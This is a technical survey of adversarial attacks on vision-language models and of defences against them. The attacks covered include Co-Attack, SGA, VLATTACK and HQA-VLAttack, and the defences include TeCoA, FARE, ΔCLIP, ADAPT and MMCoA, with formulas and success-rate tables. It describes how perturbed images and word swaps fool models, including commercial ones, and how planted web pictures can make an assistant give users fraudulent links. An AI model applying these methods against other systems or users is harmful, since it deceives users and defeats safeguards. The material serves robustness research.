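The team concluded that the fusion method hardly mattered, because the models failed at similar rates when the attacker altered only one input. That conclusion is less secure for combined attacks, which hurt ConcatBERT and MMBT Grid noticeably more than the others. The six models also differ in their image features, and six is too few to isolate the effect of fusion. All six were weak classifiers even before the attacks, and models with low-confidence predictions may be easier to fool.

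### Whether a second input helps

A second input could make a classifier more robust, since the unaltered input might outweigh the altered one, but it could also give the attacker an easier target. In *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2022) used posts from Twitter and the Chinese network Weibo to test five fake-news detectors that take both a post's text and its picture as input.

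The detectors were more than 70% accurate on unaltered Twitter posts. FGSM changes to the pictures, with a step size of 0.1, reduced their accuracy to between 30% and 40%, which is worse than guessing. Character and word changes reduced it by less than ten percentage points. In one example, a detector still recognised a fake post after an attacker added a patch to the picture or replaced a word in the text, but not after both changes.

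Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the detectors' reliance on pictures. When they paired fake text with a picture from a real story about the same event, one detector's accuracy on those posts fell to 6.44%, while swapping the text had little effect. Reliance cannot be the whole explanation, because the meme classifiers relied mainly on text and were still more vulnerable to image attacks. Pixels are also easier than words to attack using gradients.

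These results show that adding a picture can expose a detector to an easy and damaging attack. The study did not test a text-only detector against the same text attacks, so it is unclear whether one would be safer overall. Without a picture to use as well, it might lose more than ten points. All five detectors also use the same public image network, VGG19, so their shared weakness may come from that network rather than from combining two inputs.

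### Letting one change guide the other

The simplest way to generate an adversarial pair is to attack the image and the text separately and combine the results. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, found that the two changes can cancel each other out. They tested CLIP and two fusion models, ALBEF and TCL, which have separate encoders for image and text followed by a shared one.

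In a fusion model, the image change and the text change each move the combined embedding. If each moves it by a distance of 1 and the directions are 60 degrees apart, the total movement is about 1.7. If the directions are 150 degrees apart, the total is only about 0.5, less than either change achieves alone. In one test, ALBEF had to judge whether a picture supports a sentence. Attacking the picture alone succeeded 77.3% of the time, but attacking both inputs separately succeeded 70.6% of the time.

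Their remedy, Co-Attack, changes the text first, because word swaps are hard to optimise, and then searches for an image change that works with it. Retrieval has no fixed labels, so the attack moves embeddings instead of raising a classification loss. For CLIP, the image step is

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(E_I(x+\delta),\,E_I(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(E_I(x+\delta),\,E_T(t')\big)$$

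Here x is the picture, t′ is the altered caption, and 𝓛 is the KL divergence between two embeddings. The first term moves the picture's embedding away from its original position. The second moves it away from the altered caption's embedding, because the two could still match if they moved in the same direction. The constant α, set to 3, gives the second term more weight.

For a fusion model, with E_M for the combined embedding, the objective becomes

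$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(E_M(x+\delta,t'),\,E_M(x,t')\big)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(E_M(x+\delta,t'),\,E_M(x,t)\big)$$

The first term measures how much the image change adds after the caption has changed, and the second measures the total movement from the original pair. On the picture-and-sentence test, Co-Attack raised the success rate to 79.3%.

The next table gives attack success rates for retrieval on two collections of captioned photographs, Flickr30K and MSCOCO. An attack succeeds when it keeps the correct match out of first place. The image budget was 2/255, and BERT-Attack, which takes replacement words from a language model, could change one word.

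| Attack | CLIP, finding captions (Flickr30K) | CLIP, finding pictures (Flickr30K) | ALBEF, finding captions (Flickr30K) | ALBEF, finding captions (MSCOCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 19.6% | 20.9% | 7.7% | 15.0% |
| Image only | 56.2% | 43.7% | 60.0% | 54.3% |
| Both, separately | 64.0% | 51.1% | 65.7% | 60.5% |
| Co-Attack | 73.8% | 58.1% | 70.6% | 58.8% |

Coordinating the image and text attacks helps clearly on CLIP but less reliably on ALBEF, where Co-Attack did slightly worse than separate attacks on MSCOCO. An image-only attack with a stronger optimiser reached 70.2% on ALBEF with Flickr30K, almost level with Co-Attack. On CLIP, the same image-only attack reached 58.9%, well below Co-Attack's 73.8%.

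### The cost of searching pairs

Co-Attack chooses the altered caption before it changes the image, so it may miss a caption that would have worked better with some altered image. Repeating the image search for every candidate caption takes far more computation. Suppose a caption has ten words with ten possible substitutes each, giving 100 candidates for a one-word change, and the image search takes ten steps. Trying the candidates with the original image and then running the image search once takes about 110 evaluations. Repeating the search for every candidate takes 100 × 10 = 1,000.

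The gap widens as the text budget grows. With two words changed, the same caption has 4,500 candidates, so separate search takes about 4,510 evaluations and full crossing takes 45,000.

Testing many combinations of caption and picture takes less computation against a matching model, because it embeds the two independently. An attacker who already has 100 captions and ten versions of the picture can embed each once, in 110 encoder runs, and then compare all 1,000 pairs with little further computation. A fusion model has to process each pair together, which takes 1,000 runs. Even with a matching model, the comparison is incomplete, because the ten pictures come from a single search, and a search guided by a different caption would have produced different ones.

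*VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) saves computation by trying to change the image or the text alone before changing both. The attacker has a public pretrained model and can query the target, a version of that model fine-tuned for a particular task. The attack first spends half of its 40 image steps changing only the image. If that fails, it tries word swaps with the original image. Only if both fail does it combine them, using up to 20 of the altered texts closest in meaning to the original and dividing the remaining image steps among them.

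On questions about pictures, this attack succeeded against OFA, a fusion model, 78.8% of the time. Changing only the image succeeded 54.1% of the time, and swapping only words succeeded 10.2% of the time. Even with no overlap, those two attacks would have succeeded on only 64.3% of the questions, so some questions probably required changes to both inputs. A developer who tests each input separately would miss those failures. The combined attack also searched for longer, which may explain part of the difference.

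The automatic score overstated the damage to ViLT, another fusion model, because a changed answer can still be correct, such as "sofa" instead of "couch". The attack's measured success rate was 78.1%. When Yin and colleagues showed people 650 of ViLT's answers after the attack, the majority verdict was "definitely wrong" for 287 (44%) and "definitely correct" for 307.

### Captions and pictures in sets

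An attacker without access to the target model has to build the adversarial image-text pair on another model and hope that it transfers. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, found that Co-Attack's pairs transferred poorly, partly because Co-Attack moves each image away from only one caption. Each Flickr30K photograph has five captions, so the target model may still match the image to another one. This accounted for about half of the failures when they built the pairs on ALBEF and tested them on TCL.

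Their attack, SGA, uses all the captions at once:

1. Change a word in each caption to make it fit the original picture less well.
2. Change the picture so that, at five different sizes, it moves away from all the altered captions.
3. Change the caption again, this time to move it away from the altered picture.

With t′ᵢ for the altered captions and g(x′, s) for the altered picture x′ resized by a factor s, the second step is

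$$\max_{x'}\; -\sum_i\sum_s \cos\big(E_T(t'_i),\,E_I(g(x',s))\big)$$

Varying the size discourages changes that work only at one resolution. The table shows success rates for pairs built on ALBEF when the models searched for captions. Changes were again limited to 2/255 in the image and one word in the text. The Co-Attack rates differ from those in the original paper, so only comparisons within this table are reliable.

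| Attack | ALBEF itself | TCL | CLIP (transformer) | CLIP (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 52.5% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| Text only | 11.6% | 12.6% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Both, separately | 65.7% | 17.6% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Co-Attack | 77.2% | 15.2% | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| SGA | 97.2% | 45.4% | 33.4% | 34.9% |

SGA transfers much better than the other attacks to TCL, which has the same design as ALBEF but different training. This advantage almost disappears on CLIP. In image retrieval on CLIP's transformer version, SGA succeeded 44.2% of the time, slightly below separate attacks at 45.2%.

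The first two rows also qualify the finding that images are the weaker input. Image changes did more damage than text changes when the attacker had full access to ALBEF, but with this small budget they hardly transferred to other models. Most of the attack's success against CLIP came from changing a single word. As with altered reviews, some of those successes may not be model errors, because the new word can make the caption false.

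### Transfer in 2026

More recent attacks transfer much better between models. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *HQA-VLAttack* that earlier methods only lower a picture's similarity to its own captions. If the right caption scores 0.40 and a wrong one 0.30, lowering both by 0.20 still leaves the right caption first. Their attack also raises the picture's similarity to wrong captions. With the same budgets as SGA, pairs built on ALBEF succeeded 73.0% of the time against TCL and 52.2% against CLIP's transformer version. Pairs built on CLIP succeeded only 25.1% of the time against ALBEF, so results from one pair of models are a poor guide to results from another.

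Liu and colleagues choose synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings so that "love" does not become "hate". But they accept any cosine similarity above 0.4, an even looser threshold than TextFooler's, so the success rates may include captions that no longer describe their pictures.

The image budget also matters a great deal. In *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran SGA with a budget of 8/255. Attacks built on ALBEF fooled TCL 89.7% of the time, about twice the rate at 2/255, but fooled CLIP's transformer version only 39.1% of the time. The team also found that SGA's last step, the second change to the caption, tends to weaken the attack. Their own method omits that step, uses more varied words and pictures, and reached 74.9% against the same version of CLIP.

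These success rates come from models released in 2021 and 2022. Liu and colleagues give examples of newer commercial models, GPT-4o (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), describing altered pictures incorrectly. The examples show that attacks built on small public models can work on much larger ones, but not how often. These attacks changed only the pictures.

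## Robust image encoders for vision-language models, 2022 to 2026

Most developers who defend vision-language models train only the image encoder. Pixels vary continuously, so gradient attacks work well on them, and users may not notice small changes. The attacker may also be a third party. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who posts slightly altered pictures on the web. When a user asks a model about one of them, the model gives the attacker's message, such as a link to a fraudulent site. This attacker controls the picture but not the user's question.

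A robust image encoder can also protect several systems. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open models that describe pictures and answer questions about them, both pass the picture through CLIP's image encoder and feed the result to a language model. They use different language models, but pictures altered to mislead one system also misled the other.

Adversarially training only the image encoder does not defend against attacks on text. Such attacks are possible in retrieval, for example, where outsiders may write the captions. Lu and colleagues found that attacks that changed one word in a caption transferred to CLIP better than attacks that changed the image.

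### TeCoA and FARE

*Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences, explains that standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's ability to classify new categories, because it breaks the match between image and text embeddings. Chengzhi Mao and colleagues designed TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2022 to preserve that match. TeCoA applies the ordinary classification loss to CLIP's similarity scores:

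$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x,y)=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(E_I(x),E_T(t_y))\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(E_I(x),E_T(t_k))\big)}$$

Here t_y is the caption for the correct category, and the formula leaves out CLIP's temperature. The developer trains the image encoder on this loss with PGD and keeps the text encoder fixed. Training moves an attacked picture of a dog towards "a photo of a dog" and away from the other captions.

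The original version of TeCoA used two PGD steps, a perturbation budget of 1/255 and ten passes through the data. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that Schlarmann's team later got better results from TeCoA with ten steps and two passes.

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two weaknesses in TeCoA. It trains on a fixed set of captions, usually for the 1,000 ImageNet categories, so it can distort the embeddings of pictures from other categories. It also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same cosine similarity to every caption, but the second is twice as long, and LLaVA's language model receives the full vector.

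Their own method, FARE, uses neither captions nor labels. It trains the image encoder to give an attacked picture the embedding that the original CLIP encoder gave the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|E_I(x+\delta)-E_I^{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The allowed changes to a picture include no change at all, so if this loss is close to zero, the new encoder gives nearly the same embedding as the old one for clean pictures too. A developer can then replace LLaVA's encoder without retraining the language model or the layer that connects the two. TeCoA does not ensure this, because it does not compare the new embeddings with the old ones.

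Schlarmann's team also proved that keeping an image's embedding close to the original preserves zero-shot classification. If the original embedding has length ‖v‖ and the new one is a distance d away, the similarity to any caption changes by at most 2d/‖v‖. With a length of 10 and a distance of 0.05, no similarity changes by more than 0.01. A picture that scored 0.27 for the dog caption and 0.24 for the cat caption would still score at least 0.26 for dog and at most 0.25 for cat.

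FARE training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into the original CLIP.

### What the two methods achieve

Researchers usually score a model's captions with CIDEr, short for consensus-based image description evaluation. It compares the words and short phrases in a caption with those in captions that people wrote for the same picture, and gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the whole collection. Higher scores are better, and they can exceed 100.

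The table compares the encoders under attacks with a budget of 4/255. The first four columns of figures give zero-shot accuracy in percent, and the last two give LLaVA's CIDEr scores on MSCOCO (COCO).

| Encoder and training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets, attacked | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 115.5 | 3.1 |
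| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 27.0 | 98.4 | 30.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 20.5 | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 | 102.4 | 40.9 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is that it preserves more of CLIP's performance on clean images. TeCoA is more robust on ImageNet, where it trained with labels. On the other datasets, the two encoders trained at 4/255 are about equally robust. FARE's average is 0.5 points higher, almost entirely because of PCAM, a set of tissue images with two labels, where FARE scored 50.2% under attack, about the same as guessing. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% and 30.9%.

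Both encoders also stopped attacks that tried to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence. With the original encoder, these attacks always succeeded at 2/255 and 4/255. With either encoder trained at 4/255, none of 150 attempts succeeded, even with 10,000 steps per picture. But the test counted any output other than the exact sentence as a success for the defence, even a wrong description. Given one attacked picture of a yellow train, LLaVA with the TeCoA encoder described a yellow bus at a gas station, whereas with FARE it still described a train.

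Later methods often combine the two ideas. For example, PMG-AFT trains on the correct labels and keeps the new encoder's predictions close to the original's, according to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026). That paper proposes another limit on how far the embedding may move, based on how the text encoder responds near each picture.

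### Adversarial training from the start

TeCoA and FARE adapt a pretrained encoder with a little extra training. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained an encoder adversarially from scratch on DataComp-1B, which AdvXL also used. Their model, ΔCLIP, learned to match each attacked picture with its own caption rather than the others in the batch. They trained the text encoder on clean captions beforehand and then froze it, and the attacks changed only the pictures.

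ΔCLIP's training began with small images and two-step PGD to save computation, and finished with larger images and four steps. The perturbation budget was 4/255 for most of the training and 8/255 at the end. ΔCLIP processed about 5.8 billion images, counting repeats, roughly 2,000 times as many as FARE. The training took about a week on a large cluster.

On ImageNet, ΔCLIP had a clean accuracy of 74.8%. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 60.0%, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE. The gap between ΔCLIP and FARE was far larger on Stanford Cars, a set of car images, where ΔCLIP scored 88.0% under attack and FARE scored 12.7%. Wang's team suggests that brief training on ImageNet makes an encoder overfit to it. However, large-scale training did not help on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where ΔCLIP scored 5.0% under attack and FARE scored 11.1%.

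They then built LLaVA models with this encoder. For some of these models, they also attacked the pictures during instruction tuning, when LLaVA learns to follow requests. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO and percent accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures.

| Encoder and instruction tuning | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, 8/255 |
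|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ordinary | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| FARE (4/255), ordinary | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP, ordinary | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP, attacked at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| ΔCLIP, attacked at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Adversarial instruction tuning at 8/255 adds 11.3 points on questions under attack at that budget, but it lowers scores by 5.3 points on clean questions and 11.5 CIDEr points on clean captions. The comparison with FARE also favours ΔCLIP, because ΔCLIP is a larger network and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels rather than 224 by 224. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of training from scratch.

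In another test, attackers with a budget of 16/255 tried to make the models produce an exact sentence. They succeeded 3.3% of the time against the model tuned at 8/255 and 65.0% of the time against LLaVA with FARE. Some of the altered images seemed to contain visible parts of the target sentence. An attack on a robust model may have to change what people see, as with the CIFAR-10 horse that came to look like a dog.

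### Predicting which encoders will transfer

Training a LLaVA model with every available robust encoder would take a lot of computation. In a June 2026 study, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, proposed a quick test to choose among them. They freeze a robust encoder E_r and train a single linear map, W, that turns its embeddings into CLIP's:

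$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,1-\cos\big(E_I(x),\,W E_r(x)\big)\big]$$

A linear map can rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates of an embedding, but it cannot add information that the encoder has discarded. After this training, the researchers can use CLIP's captions to classify the mapped embeddings, and they measure accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 1/255. A high score means that the encoder still distinguishes the kinds of things that captions describe when it is under attack.

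In the test, two AdvXL networks, which first trained on attacked web pictures and their captions and then on ImageNet, did much better than four networks trained adversarially on ImageNet alone. Malik and colleagues then trained full LLaVA models with both AdvXL networks (H and G), one of the ImageNet-only networks (ViT-B/16, a medium-sized transformer), and AdvXLCLIP-L, an AdvXL encoder without the final ImageNet training. Sim-CLIP is a method similar to FARE, and both encoders were trained with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

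The table gives average CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets and average accuracy in percent on four question-answering datasets. The attack has a budget of 8/255. It runs APGD against several correct answers in turn, then tries again at higher numerical precision on the images where this failed.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
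| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE, the best plug-in encoder, by 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points under attack. The two networks are the same size, so size cannot explain the gain. But LLaVA has to be trained to use AdvXLCLIP-L's embeddings, whereas FARE can be added to an existing model without this training.

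The study gives little evidence for its claim that the alignment test can predict these results. Only three of the encoders it tested for alignment were used in full LLaVA models, and it gives no alignment score for AdvXLCLIP-L, the best performer in the table. The test did rank the two AdvXL encoders above ViT-B/16, and they later performed better in the full models too.

Malik's team also concludes that training on captioned images is the critical factor, and that the requirement to stay close to CLIP's embeddings limits FARE. This comparison alone doesn't establish either conclusion, because ViT-B/16 is smaller than the AdvXL networks and trained on far fewer images, and FARE was trained for only two epochs on ImageNet. Adversarially training a large encoder on web images without captions would separate the effect of captions from that of scale. AdvXLCLIP-L outperformed the larger AdvXL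 networks, which had further training on ImageNet categories, and this is better evidence for the team's view.

### Adversarial training of the whole model

Malik's team next tried adversarial training on LLaVA itself. For a picture x, a prompt q and a correct answer with words y₁, y₂ and so on, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\sum_t\log P_\theta\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x+\delta,\,q\big)\Big]$$

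The term y_{<t} stands for the answer's earlier words. The attack used three PGD steps at 4/255 and changed only the image, not the prompt or the answer. The gradient passes through the language model, and training updates that model, but the adversarial training covers only images even though the model is multi-modal.

With the original CLIP encoder, the training made LLaVA worse. Its average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and its accuracy on clean questions fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Scores under the strongest attack were already close to zero and had little room to fall, but under a weaker attack at 4/255 the average caption score dropped from 9.6 to 3.3.

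The encoder stayed frozen during this training, which probably explains much of the failure. An attack can move a fragile encoder's embedding of a dog to where a bus's embedding would normally be. The language model then has to learn to answer "dog" for that embedding, even though it should answer "bus" when the same embedding comes from a clean picture. Letting the encoder change may not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues trained the encoder slowly along with the rest of LLaVA in their adversarial training, and they report that using ordinary CLIP produced "a completely crashed model".

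Adversarial training that started from AdvXLCLIP-L improved scores under attack but lowered them on clean images. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, the CIDEr score for captions rose from 41.6 to 43.5, and accuracy on questions rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, accuracy on questions fell from 51.9% to 49.4%. The study reports that the clean caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1, but the individual scores in its appendix average 88.8 rather than 92.1. With either figure, the caption score fell more on clean images than it rose under attack.

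The robust encoder stayed frozen in these runs as well. When the researchers unfroze it, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. They suggest that instruction tuning, which uses far less data than the encoder's original training, damages the robust embeddings. They also tried attacking images during LLaVA's first training stage, when only the connecting layer is trained, but this brought no clear benefit.

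Robust encoders also reduced harmful output in tests with pictures altered to get past a model's safeguards, although Schlarmann's team calls its own test preliminary.

### Random noise at test time

A developer can also add random noise to each picture before an ordinary LLaVA model processes it, without changing the model. Malik and colleagues found that this raised scores under attack from near zero to levels comparable with robust models and hardly changed scores on clean pictures. They explain that an attack moves the picture's embedding to an unstable position, and noise tends to push it back. Without noise, the embeddings of attacked and clean pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.53, and strong noise raised it to 0.71. With their robust model, the similarity was about 0.95 with or without noise.

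In the main test, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients but does not know about the noise. The researchers call this a black-box setting, although an attack with that access to the model is usually called white-box. An attacker who expects noise can average the loss over many noisy copies of the picture, much as Athalye and colleagues did against randomised defences. Malik's team tried such an attack, with noise covering the same range as the defence, and found that the defence still helped substantially.

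They nevertheless state that the benefit does not extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker. Noise may therefore protect against altered pictures prepared for ordinary LLaVA models, but scores obtained with noise are not comparable with those of a robust encoder tested against an attack designed for it. The team also tried changing the prompt, for example by warning the model that the picture might have been altered, but this barely helped ordinary models under the strongest attack.

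### Tuning the prompt

Adversarial prompt tuning takes less computation than training an encoder. The developer freezes both of CLIP's encoders, replaces the words "a photo of a" in the text prompt with a few vectors, and trains those vectors so that CLIP classifies attacked pictures correctly. The attacks change only the picture, even though the vectors enter through the text encoder.

In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (August 2026) found that this method overfits to the categories used in training. As training continued, robustness held steady on those categories but declined on new ones. They attribute this to shortcuts, meaning patterns that help classify attacked pictures from the training categories but not from others.

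Their method, ADAPT, trains a main prompt alongside several decoys. The decoys learn to classify the attacked pictures while moving away from the meaning of the handwritten prompt, so that they pick up shortcuts. The main prompt minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}+\beta\,\|t-t_H\|_1+\lambda\cos^2(\bar t,\,\bar t_d)$$

L_adv is the classification loss on attacked images, t holds the main prompt's text embeddings for all categories, and t_H holds those of the handwritten prompt. The last term compares the main prompt's average embedding with a decoy's and is zero when the two are at right angles. The developer discards the decoys after training.

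The researchers trained and tested with perturbations of up to 1/255 and 4/255. The table gives average accuracy in percent on 11 datasets at 4/255. Training used 16 images per category from half of each dataset's categories, and the other half are the new categories. FAP and ADAPT-M also learn vectors for the image encoder.

| Method | Training categories, clean | Training categories, attacked | New categories, clean | New categories, attacked |
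|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, no prompt tuning | 44.5 | 14.6 | 42.2 | 16.1 |
| APT (text prompt only) | 58.6 | 27.4 | 30.1 | 11.0 |
| ADAPT | 60.0 | 27.5 | 39.0 | 15.7 |
| FAP | 58.0 | 28.0 | 39.8 | 16.2 |
| ADAPT-M | 56.8 | 28.5 | 41.4 | 17.8 |

Prompt tuning nearly doubles robust accuracy on the training categories. On new categories, ordinary adversarial prompt tuning lowers robust accuracy. ADAPT recovers most of that loss but still scores slightly below TeCoA without any tuning. Removing the term that keeps the prompt close to the handwritten one reduced ADAPT's robust accuracy on new categories the most, from 15.7% to 12.5%, while removing the decoys reduced it only to 14.8%. Staying close to the original embeddings helps here, as it does in FARE.

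The table's scores under attack come from 100-step PGD. Chen and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on ten of the datasets. Under AutoAttack, ADAPT-M scored 13.8% on new categories, compared with 13.2% for TeCoA without tuning.

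## Adversarial training on image and text together, 2020 to 2026

Adversarial training of CLIP's image encoder leaves its text encoder just as easy to fool. Several surveys and guides therefore recommend adversarial training on more than one kind of input. IBM advises companies that training on adversarial examples from several domains can make a model more resilient, and lists this alongside filtering inputs and keeping the modalities more separate inside the model. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, a survey for people who build such systems, Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) warn that there is no "silver bullet". They add that changes to training are particularly helpful when attackers target several modalities, but give no measurements to support this.

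Other researchers expect more from the method and are more cautious about the computation it requires. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) call adapting adversarial training to large vision, language and multi-modal models a priority for the next one to two years, but warn that just scaling up existing methods could take too much computation. They set defences that also handle interactions between modalities as a goal for three to five years. In *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that most defences deal with one modality at a time, and that researchers have barely explored how changes to different inputs work together.

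For a picture x with text t, the proposal amounts to this objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}_I,\;t'\in\mathcal{S}_T(t)} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,t',\,y)\Big]$$

Here 𝒮_I is the set of allowed changes to the image, and 𝒮_T(t) is the set of allowed rewordings of the text. The attacker chooses both changes together, but to save computation, the best-documented methods alter one input at a time instead of searching over pairs.

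### Moving both embeddings

Zhe Gan and colleagues published VILLA in 2020, an early example of large-scale adversarial training on both images and text. They worked with fusion models and altered the embeddings of image regions and words rather than the pixels and words themselves. They altered one input at a time and left the other clean. To save computation, they reused gradient calculations, as in free training.

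VILLA was meant mainly to raise clean accuracy on tasks such as answering questions about pictures, and it did, much as FreeLB had for text. In both cases, higher clean accuracy is not evidence of robustness to actual word swaps.

### The two losses of MMCoA

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, trained CLIP on altered pixels and real word substitutions. Their method, multimodal contrastive adversarial training (MMCoA), updates both encoders and uses two losses. With x′ for the altered picture and t′ for the altered caption, the losses for the i-th pair in a batch are

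$$L_{\text{image}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(E_I(x'_i),E_T(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(E_I(x'_i),E_T(t_k))/\tau\big)}$$

$$L_{\text{text}}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(E_I(x_i),E_T(t'_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(E_I(x_i),E_T(t'_k))/\tau\big)}$$

and training minimises ½L_image + ½L_text. The image loss, which is essentially TeCoA's, moves an altered picture of a dog towards the clean caption "This is a photo of a dog". The text loss moves the clean picture towards an altered caption, such as "This is a photo of a puppy".

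Zhou and colleagues considered but rejected two other designs. They argue that matching each altered input with its own clean version would not help keep pictures aligned with text, and that matching altered pictures with altered captions would give the encoders no reliable target. As a result, MMCoA never trains on a pair with both the picture and the caption altered, although the combined attack used to test it alters both.

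The image attack was PGD, with ten steps in training and 100 in testing. The text attack was BERT-Attack, limited to replacing one word or word piece, with ten candidate replacements. The table shows accuracy in percent after training and testing on the same dataset. "Ordinary fine-tuning" means training both encoders further on clean pairs.

| Dataset and training | Image attack | Text attack | Both | Clean |
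|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original CLIP | 9.32 | 79.74 | 11.65 | 88.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning | 63.93 | 96.21 | 64.39 | 97.01 |
| CIFAR-10, TeCoA | 85.06 | 92.04 | 79.53 | 95.88 |
| CIFAR-10, MMCoA | 84.55 | 96.16 | 84.52 | 96.17 |
| ImageNet, original CLIP | 0.79 | 13.65 | 1.80 | 59.16 |
| ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning | 3.88 | 17.61 | 3.47 | 64.57 |
| ImageNet, TeCoA | 41.47 | 15.84 | 11.96 | 63.29 |
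| ImageNet, MMCoA | 46.58 | 41.34 | 30.02 | 67.79 |

Under the combined attack on ImageNet, MMCoA scores 30.02% and TeCoA scores 11.96%. Their scores are much closer on CIFAR-10. The text attack is weak on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and strong on ImageNet, which has 1,000, probably because a changed name is more likely to resemble another category's name when there are more categories.

The image attack had a budget of only 1/255. On CIFAR-10, a model fine-tuned without adversarial examples kept 63.93% accuracy under this attack, whereas ordinary training gives almost no robustness at the more common budget of 8/255. Zhou and colleagues also set each PGD step to 1/255, so if the search starts at the original image, each step moves a pixel by the whole budget and the search cannot make finer adjustments.

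Against the original CLIP, the combined attack was weaker than the image attack alone, leaving higher accuracy on both datasets (1.80% compared with 0.79% on ImageNet, for example). An attacker who may change both inputs can always leave the caption unchanged, so a well-designed combined attack would never do worse than the image attack. Zhou and colleagues generated the two changes separately, so the changes can weaken each other's effect. A better combined attack might therefore reduce MMCoA's accuracy below 30.02%.

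MMCoA and TeCoA were also tested against Co-Attack, which chooses the image change to suit the altered caption. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, MMCoA's accuracy was 39.19% when the image and caption were changed separately, but 22.88% under Co-Attack. TeCoA's accuracy fell only from 19.80% to 17.94%, so Co-Attack removed most of MMCoA's lead. On CIFAR-10, however, Co-Attack was the weaker of the two attacks, and MMCoA's accuracy under it was 87.96%.

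### Where the gain comes from

Zhou and colleagues also trained with each loss separately. The table shows their ImageNet results in percent.

| Training loss | Image attack | Text attack | Both | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image loss only | 32.64 | 13.42 | 9.93 | 53.47 |
| Text loss only | 3.14 | 50.75 | 8.01 | 51.54 |
| Both losses | 46.58 | 41.34 | 30.02 | 67.79 |

Each loss mainly protects against its own kind of attack, and neither helps much against the combined attack. Using both losses triples accuracy under the combined attack, but accuracy under the text attack is nine points lower than with the text loss alone. More surprisingly, the text loss also raises accuracy under image attacks, from 32.64% to 46.58%.

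The improvement against image attacks could come partly from clean data rather than from altered captions. The image loss uses only altered pictures, so adding the text loss introduces clean ones, though never paired with clean captions. Clean accuracy also rises by more than 14 points with both losses. A run that added clean pairs to the image loss, with no altered captions, would separate the two explanations.

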